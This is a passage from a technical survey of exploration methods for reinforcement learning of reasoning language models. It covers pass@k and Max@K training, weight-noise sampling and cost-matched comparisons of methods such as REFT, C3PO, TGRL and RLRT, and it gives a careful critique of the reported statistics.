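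Every method had 300 updates, each on 4 prompts with 16 rollouts. Exploration-Distillation used 200 for the explorers and 100 for the student. These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B pass@64 | Qwen3-4B pass@1 | Qwen3-4B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.4 | 73.8 | 61.1 | 79.9 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 81.1 |
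| One round, one explorer | 48.9 | 77.8 | 64.7 | 84.5 |
| Several rounds | 51.8 | 83.0 | 66.5 | 87.6 |

Ministral-3-3B improved similarly, with pass@64 rising from 60.1% with DAPO to 72.6%. When the total number of updates was fixed, adding rounds raised pass@1 more than adding explorers did, and combining the two worked best.

The filter and the student's own reinforcement learning both seem necessary. On the 2024 AIME, one round of the full method scored 52.8% and DAPO scored 50.1%. Leaving out either the filter or the final reinforcement learning gave 49.8%. However, these differences are small for a test of 30 problems, and over half of the one-round gain on Qwen3-1.7B comes from the 2026 AIME.

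The student and DAPO get the same number of updates and use the same number of rollouts for them, but the student also gets extra fine-tuning, and its reinforcement learning uses a fifth of DAPO's learning rate. The reported tables don't include a run of the same pipeline with the bonus weight set to zero, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from novelty rather than from filtering, fine-tuning and restarting.

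The paper also states that a single round beats DAPO trained for four times as many steps. The longer run's scores are exactly halfway between ordinary DAPO's and the single round's, again for every model and every k. This pattern also needs an explanation, and together the two patterns are a reason to wait for an independent replication before building on the method.

### Training for pass@k

Instead of defining novelty, a trainer can optimise pass@k directly. By the chain rule, the gradient of a prompt's pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is

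∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

where ∇p is the gradient that ordinary training follows. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, emphasise that the new objective only reweights this gradient. The weight is k times the probability that k − 1 other attempts all fail. For k = 8:

| Success rate p | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 5.6 |
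| 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 |

A prompt with a success rate of 0.05 counts about 90 times as much as one with a success rate of 0.5. On any single prompt, the update still only raises the success rate, and the formula doesn't reward two different solutions more than the same solution twice.

Pass@k training encourages variety by shifting weight between prompts. Suppose algebra solves half of the prompts and geometry the other half, and the model can't distinguish the two halves. Always choosing algebra gives an average of 0.5 for both pass@1 and pass@8, while choosing between the methods at random leaves pass@1 at 0.5 but raises pass@8 to 0.996. Ordinary training doesn't favor the mixture, but pass@k training does, because it gives more weight to prompts that need the neglected method.

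#### From groups to advantages

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) first implemented this by dividing each prompt's rollouts into subgroups of k. Each subgroup gets the reward of its best member, and all its members, including the wrong ones, receive the same resulting advantage. Drawing random, overlapping subgroups from 32 rollouts gave a pass@k close to that of separate subgroups from 128.

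Their final version averages over all possible subgroups, so it needs no random draws. With N rollouts, of which W are wrong, the average subgroup reward is

R = 1 − C(W, k) / C(N, k)

and each correct rollout gets the advantage √((1 − R)/R). The wrong rollouts share an equal negative total. For N = 8 and k = 4:

| Correct rollouts | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Pass@4, correct | Pass@4, wrong |
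|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0 | 0 |

When five or more rollouts are correct, every subgroup of four contains at least one correct rollout, so the prompt gives no training signal. The model therefore stops training on prompts it already solves most of the time, where Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that overtraining sets in. However, it is also not trained to become fully reliable on them.

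Chen, Qin and colleagues applied pass@k training to a model already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its pass@k rose without loss of pass@1. Returning to ordinary training then improved pass@1 further, and a 7B model overtook GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on Enigmata, a set of logic puzzles.

#### Max@K estimators

Max@K extends pass@k to graded rewards, such as the share of tests a program passes, by optimising the best reward among K attempts. Several estimators of its gradient exist, and Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, show how they relate. For each rollout i among the B rollouts in a group, they define the advantage

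Aᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ

where uᵢ is the average best reward over subgroups of K that contain i, and vᵢ is the same average over subgroups that leave it out. With one correct rollout in 8 and K = 4, the correct one gets 1 − 0 = 1. A wrong one has a correct companion in 3/7 of the subgroups that contain it, while 4/7 of the subgroups without it contain the correct rollout, so it gets −1/7, or −0.14.

These match the one-success row in the table above. In general, Chen, Qin and colleagues' advantages differ from Aᵢ only by a positive factor for each group, so there is little reason to switch a trainer that already uses them.

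PKPO, an earlier estimator, gives the correct rollout 1 and the wrong ones 0. Its gradient is also right on average, but its advantages don't sum to zero, which adds noise. At the end of training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the centred version, MaxPO, had an estimated 77.4% less gradient variance than PKPO, based on the optimizer's internal statistics. Its pass@256, averaged over five benchmarks, was 2.4% higher than PKPO's on that model and 5.2% higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO was still competitive at very small k. Takashiro and colleagues used K = 2 in these runs, and their estimator requires K to be smaller than the group size.

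#### When every rollout fails

Pass@k training gives the highest weight to prompts with the lowest success rates, but it still learns nothing from a group in which every response is wrong. Every subgroup then has the same reward of 0, so the estimated gradient is zero no matter how large the weight is.

An even more selective estimator credits a rollout with the difference it makes to the group's best reward. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out that this gives a signal only when exactly one of k rollouts succeeds. For k = 8, this happens in 28% of groups at a success rate of 0.05 and in 3% at 0.5.

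An all-wrong group provides a training signal only if there is a reward or penalty that doesn't depend on comparing the verifier's marks within the group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) analyses a fixed penalty of −c for every wrong rollout. With this penalty, updates from all-wrong groups of size G point, on average, in the direction of c/G × ∇pass@G. Making sampled failures less likely therefore raises pass@G on average, which fits Chen, Zheng and colleagues' finding that training only on all-wrong groups improved pass@256.

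But this holds only on average. Any single update lowers the probability of the sampled failures, and most of that probability may go to other failures. When correct solutions are very rare, the average update toward them is tiny compared with the noise from the sampled failures.

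## Comparing the methods at equal cost

Most of the gains described so far were reported by a method's own developers, who compared it with GRPO on models and data they chose. To rank the methods, a study has to start them from the same checkpoint, train them on the same problems with the same loss, and give them the same budget, measured in the same unit. It also has to tune each of them about equally hard, because a new method looks better than it is if the others run at default settings.

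### How the unit changes the ranking

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with TGRL and with DAPO on the same hardware. They tracked the sum of the accuracies on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which can reach 2 at most:

| Method | Training step | Hours | Summed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGRL | 40 | 6.4 | 0.925 |
| DAPO | 30 | 10.0 | 0.952 |
| TGRL | 60 | 10.2 | 1.060 |

DAPO improved more per step, scoring higher after 30 steps than TGRL did after 40. But its steps took about 20 minutes each, compared with about 10 for TGRL, so TGRL improved more per hour. Much of the difference is probably because DAPO replaces zero-advantage groups with new ones.

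Lin and colleagues conclude that TGRL reached a target score of 0.9045 in 36% less time than DAPO. The 36% figure is rough because the steps they list are all multiples of ten. If they evaluated only every ten steps, DAPO could have passed the target at any point between about 6.7 and 10.0 hours.

Most studies match methods by rollouts per prompt. Three of the comparisons in this section also report times, and these are the ratios to GRPO:

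| Method | What the ratio covers | Time relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| REFT | Generation | 1.00 |
| Higher temperature at uncertain tokens | Generation | 1.34 |
| Mixed temperatures within a group | Generation | 3.80 |
| LATR | Generation | 4.81 |
| Weight noise, one noisy model per step | Whole step | 1.01 |
| Weight noise, four noisy models per group | Whole step | 1.54 |
| TGRL | Whole step | About 1.5 |
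| DAPO | Whole step | About 2.9 |

The first four rows come from Kim and No, and the weight-noise rows come from Venkatkrishna and colleagues. The last two are calculated from the steps and hours that Lin and colleagues report. The first four ratios cover only generation, which is part of a step, so they overstate how much longer a whole step takes. If generation takes half of a GRPO step, LATR makes the whole step 2.9 times as long.

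Some of these overheads come from the software implementation. In its developers' tests, LATR lengthened steps by only about 10%. Kim and No's version uses a separate, slower generator to build the tree, for up to 1,024 tokens, before the fast inference engine takes over. Their 3B model's answers on GSM8K average about 250 tokens, so the slower generator may write many of them in full. The overhead of mixed temperatures is harder to remove with better software, because high-temperature rollouts run long and the update can't start until the longest one finishes.

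### REFT and its rivals on GSM8K

Kim and No's comparison holds more fixed than the others do. Every method trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO's loss and 8 rollouts per prompt, and only the construction of the rollouts differs. Training uses LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Besides three published methods, Kim and No tested variants of their own idea at other positions. The scores are percentages:

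| Rollouts | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (GRPO) | 84.53 | 95.38 | 98.64 |
| LATR | 84.61 | 96.06 | 97.73 |
| Mixed temperatures | 85.06 | 95.45 | 98.33 |
| REFT's rule at the second token | 85.29 | 95.60 | 98.48 |
| REFT's rule at the most uncertain early token | 85.37 | 95.45 | 97.95 |
| First token sampled at T = 2 | 85.59 | 95.83 | 98.56 |
| Higher temperature at uncertain tokens | 85.67 | 95.68 | 97.95 |
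| REFT | 86.28 | 96.13 | 99.39 |

Every alternative beat GRPO at pass@1 and pass@8, but only REFT also beat it at pass@64, where the others fell below it. Kim and No interpret this as the familiar tradeoff of losing coverage to gain accuracy, which REFT avoids.

The pattern looks less firm when the differences are counted in problems. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so one problem equals 0.08 percentage points. At pass@64, sampling the first token at T = 2 solved one problem fewer than GRPO, and LATR solved 12 fewer. REFT's lead over LATR at pass@8 is also a single problem. At pass@1, which uses one sampled answer per problem, REFT leads the best published rival by 0.6 points, less than the standard error of about one point.

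REFT's advantage over GRPO is better supported. Over three training runs, pass@1 averaged 84.6% with GRPO and 86.2% with REFT, and runs of the same method differed by only about 0.3 points. Kim and No did not repeat the runs for the other methods, so the order among those could easily change.

LATR's result is also weak evidence because of its schedule of shrinking trees, which Kim and No copied. In their version, branching stops by step 277 and the runs last up to 1,000 steps, so LATR and GRPO sampled in the same way for most of the run.

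The alternatives to REFT would look worse if all methods were given equal time. Mixed temperatures gained 0.5 points but took 3.8 times the generation time, which would be enough to sample ordinary groups of about 30 responses. A similar increase in group size helped more in the C-GRPO experiments, though those used a different model. REFT needs no extra compute. In three runs that Kim and No profiled, its responses were 5.6% shorter on average and it used 0.4% fewer GPU hours.

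### Noise in the weights

All the samplers described so far change how the trainer picks tokens from the model's distribution. Venkatkrishna and colleagues change the model instead. Before it writes anything, they add a little random noise to every weight:

θ̂ = m + σz

where m is the trained value of the weight, z is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the noise. Unlike a higher temperature, this noise can change which token is the most likely. It also stays the same for a whole rollout, so a noisy model that leans towards geometry keeps leaning that way, while temperature rolls the dice again at every token.

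The size of the noise differs from weight to weight:

σ = 1 / √(λ(h + δ))

Here h estimates how sharply the loss curves when that weight changes, δ is a tiny constant, and λ controls the overall amount of noise. A weight that matters a lot gets little noise. Training starts with h = 0.001 for every weight, so with λ = 10⁹ the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.001. The IVON optimizer replaces the usual AdamW and learns m and h together.

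The family of methods is called 3PO. B3PO uses one noisy model for the whole step. M3PO uses four in turn, each with its own groups of 4 rollouts. C3PO, the most successful version, mixes them within a group:

1. The trainer draws four noisy copies of the model.
2. Each copy writes 4 rollouts for every prompt.
3. The trainer computes advantages over all 16 rollouts of a prompt.
4. It draws a fifth noisy copy for the update and drops every rollout whose probability under this copy is less than half or more than twice what it was under the copy that wrote it.
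5. IVON updates m and h.

Training made no progress without the fourth step, but the filter is strict. A rollout of 1,000 tokens passes only if its log-probability per token differs by less than 0.0007 on average. Discarded rollouts still use compute, so anyone who tries C3PO should log how many it discards.

#### Results on two 7B models

Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared 3PO with GRPO and three rivals on Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5-Math, both with 7 billion parameters. The rivals were an entropy bonus, KL-Cov and a version of Polaris that raises the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 once entropy has fallen to 85% of its starting value. Every method got 16 rollouts per prompt and 559 steps. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

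| Method | Olmo 3 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.0 | 32.7 |
| GRPO | 43.0 | 45.4 |
| Entropy bonus | 42.4 | 43.0 |
| Polaris | 41.5 | 45.8 |
| KL-Cov | 42.3 | 45.1 |
| B3PO | 42.7 | 46.2 |
| M3PO | 43.2 | 46.4 |
| C3PO | 44.0 | 46.9 |

C3PO scored highest on both models, and none of the three other methods clearly beat plain GRPO on either. Most of the differences are small compared with the noise. The paper reports standard errors of about 0.5 and 0.35 points for these averages, but calculating them from its errors for the separate benchmarks gives about 1.1, if those errors are independent. On the 2024 AIME with Olmo 3, C3PO produced 5 more correct answers than GRPO out of 240.

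These runs made one update per batch, so KL-Cov's penalty had no effect and the method should have behaved almost exactly like GRPO. It still scored 0.7 and 0.3 points lower, which gives a rough indication of the noise.

Three repeated runs on Olmo 3 provide better evidence for C3PO, which beat GRPO every time, by 0.89 points on average. Part of that gain may come from switching the optimizer to IVON. But when C3PO used IVON with noise of equal size on every weight, it scored 42.1%, below GRPO, so neither the optimizer nor the noise is enough by itself to beat GRPO.

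Venkatkrishna and colleagues tuned C3PO more than the other methods. They tried two strengths of the entropy bonus, and training collapsed with the larger one. They tried three thresholds for Polaris and used the original settings for KL-Cov. For C3PO, they tested three values of λ and five numbers of noisy models on Olmo 3, and they report the results as accuracy on the same benchmarks. C3PO beat GRPO at only one of the three noise levels. It scored 41.4% with λ = 10¹⁰ and collapsed to zero with λ = 10⁸. The best value for Olmo 3 was too noisy for Qwen2.5-Math.

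#### Rescued prompts and malformed rollouts

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also counted rescued and lost prompts on Olmo 3. M3PO and C3PO rescued more prompts than they lost throughout training. B3PO also rescued more early on, but its advantage faded. The entropy bonus, KL-Cov and Polaris had no net rescues, and Polaris fell further behind GRPO as training continued.

Polaris and the entropy bonus failed in different ways. Polaris kept producing malformed rollouts, as expected at a temperature of 1.4. Late in training, the entropy bonus produced even fewer malformed rollouts than 3PO, but its extra randomness led mostly to wrong answers. M3PO and C3PO produced fewer malformed and fewer incorrect rollouts than GRPO.

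This is the most direct evidence in the four comparisons that a method explores usefully, but it covers one model, and the paper reports the result only in a plot, without numbers.

#### The price in hours

C3PO needs 0.8% more computation per step than GRPO, but a step takes 4.18 minutes instead of 2.72. The inference engine has to load four sets of weights one after another and run a small batch with each, which wastes much of its parallelism. Venkatkrishna and colleagues fairly attribute this to a fault in current software, but anyone who runs C3PO today still has to wait longer for each step.

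In the programming experiment, C3PO's saving over GRPO depends on whether it is measured in rollouts or hours. C3PO matched GRPO's 270-step score on LiveCodeBench after 162 steps, using 40% fewer rollouts. If the step times from the mathematics runs also apply here, C3PO took 11.3 hours and GRPO took 12.2, a saving of 8%.

### An entropy bonus and TAMPO on Qwen3-14B

Lin and colleagues tested two strengths of an entropy bonus, as well as TAMPO, which learns the sampling temperature from advantages. Each method had four rollouts per prompt. In a separate experiment they doubled the group size for GRPO and TGRL, which makes a useful yardstick. Accuracy is in percent:

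| Method | Rollouts per prompt | 2024 AIME | Average of five other benchmarks | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 57.5 | 68.9 | 67.0 |
| Entropy bonus, 0.0001 | 4 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 67.8 |
| Entropy bonus, 0.001 | 4 | 57.1 | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| TAMPO | 4 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 68.0 |
| TGRL | 4 | 63.4 | 70.5 | 69.4 |
| GRPO | 8 | 60.8 | 69.3 | 67.9 |
| TGRL | 8 | 66.0 | 69.7 | 69.1 |

The gains of TAMPO and the weaker entropy bonus come entirely from the 2024 AIME. On the other five benchmarks together, neither did better than GRPO. When Lin and colleagues evaluated GRPO five times on the 2024 AIME, the results had a standard deviation of 3.8 points, which is more than the 3.3 points one problem is worth. Sixteen independent answers to each of 30 fixed problems should give a standard deviation of at most 2.3 points, so either something else varied between the evaluations or five evaluations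 are too few to measure the spread.

Doubling GRPO's rollouts raised the average about as much as either method did. Someone with spare compute could have gotten a similar improvement this way, without a new algorithm or any tuning.

TGRL with four rollouts beat GRPO with eight by 1.5 points. The two may take about the same time per step, since a TGRL step takes about 1.5 times as long as a GRPO step with four rollouts. But the size of the lead is uncertain. With four rollouts, about two thirds of TGRL's lead over TAMPO came from one benchmark of olympiad problems, where TGRL also led GRPO by 4.2 points. With eight rollouts, it led GRPO on that benchmark by 0.2 points. Doubling the rollouts also slightly lowered TGRL's overall average, which suggests that training runs can differ by a point or so by chance.

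On the smaller Qwen3-4B, TAMPO's gain over GRPO was half a point (63.3% against 62.8%), and TGRL scored 64.5%.

### An entropy bonus and DIVER against RLRT

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Rebellious Student*, compare exploration methods with their own RLRT, which changes how much credit each token gets. In a correct rollout, RLRT compares two probabilities for every token: P, which the model gave it, and P′, which the same model gives it after also seeing a correct solution. It multiplies the token's advantage by

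(1 − λ) + λ clip(P/P′, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)

with λ = 0.5 and, for base models, ε = 1. A token with P = 0.3 and P′ = 0.15 gets a multiplier of 1.5, and one with P′ = 0.6 gets 0.75. RLRT thus favours choices that the informed model would have been less likely to make but that still led to the right answer. Like any bonus for correct rollouts, it does nothing for a group in which every answer is wrong.

In the comparison, each method trained Qwen3-8B-Base with 8 rollouts per prompt and was evaluated by pass@k up to k = 256 on the 2024 and 2026 AIME. The entropy method stayed close to GRPO and fell slightly below it at small k. DIVER was a little better than GRPO, mostly at large k. RLRT scored highest at every k. The paper shows these results only as curves.

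The paper cites *Reasoning with Exploration* for its entropy method. That work adjusts advantages according to entropy rather than rewarding entropy itself, so this "entropy bonus" is probably a different algorithm from the one in the two previous comparisons.

Kim and colleagues tuned ε separately for each type of model but ran the baselines with their recommended settings. The choice of benchmarks also favours RLRT. The exploration comparison leaves out the 2025 AIME, where RLRT led GRPO by 1.3 points in average accuracy in the main results for this model, compared with 8.1 points on the 2024 AIME and 5.4 on the 2026 one.

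RLRT's loss also differed from GRPO's in dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 8, this multiplies the advantage of a lone success by 3.0, but that of each success by 2.0 when there are four, so RLRT put relatively more weight on hard prompts. This probably explains little of the result, because with ε = 0.2, RLRT kept the division but barely changed the token weights, and its training score stayed close to GRPO's.

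### The same methods in other people's hands

In all four comparisons, the winner is the method that the researchers had invented. The results for the losers are more informative, because nobody involved had a reason to make them look good. This table sets each method's gain in accuracy in its developers' own tests beside its gain here, in percentage points over ordinary training:

| Method | Its developers' tests | Tests by a competitor |
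|---|---|---|
| KL-Cov | +2.0 (7B) | −0.7 and −0.3 (7B) |
| TAMPO | +1.9 (1.5B) | +1.0 (14B) and +0.5 (4B) |
| LATR | +5.7 | +0.1 |
| Higher temperature at uncertain tokens | +3.6 | +1.1 |
| DIVER | +2.3 | Slightly positive |

Every method did worse when other groups tested it than in its original paper. Differences in setup explain some of the drop. The models and problems differ, GSM8K leaves less room for improvement than competition problems do, and KL-Cov could hardly work with one update per batch. But developers also choose settings that suit their method, and they are more likely to publish when the results are good. A reader planning a run should therefore expect worse results than the original paper reports. The same caution applies to REFT, C3PO, TGRL and RLRT until someone else tests them.

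Methods meant to increase diversity don't always do so. In *Guided-RLVR*, Yang and colleagues measured how much rollouts differed in text and in equations on 500 competition problems. Models trained with entropy-shaped advantages or RepExp's novelty bonus produced less varied rollouts than models trained with plain GRPO at every sample size from 8 to 128.

LATR is the only tree method in the four comparisons, and Kim and No timed it without giving GRPO the same number of hours. None of the comparisons includes tree methods that share text to save tokens, such as Tree-GRPO, so they can't show whether that saving outweighs the overhead of managing a tree.

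The other gap is scale, since none of the four tests rival exploration methods on a model with more than 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek chose separate rollouts over tree search for a much larger model, which hints that separate rollouts may work better at that scale. But this doesn't show how a temperature schedule, a diversity bonus or weight noise would have done with the same hardware and time.
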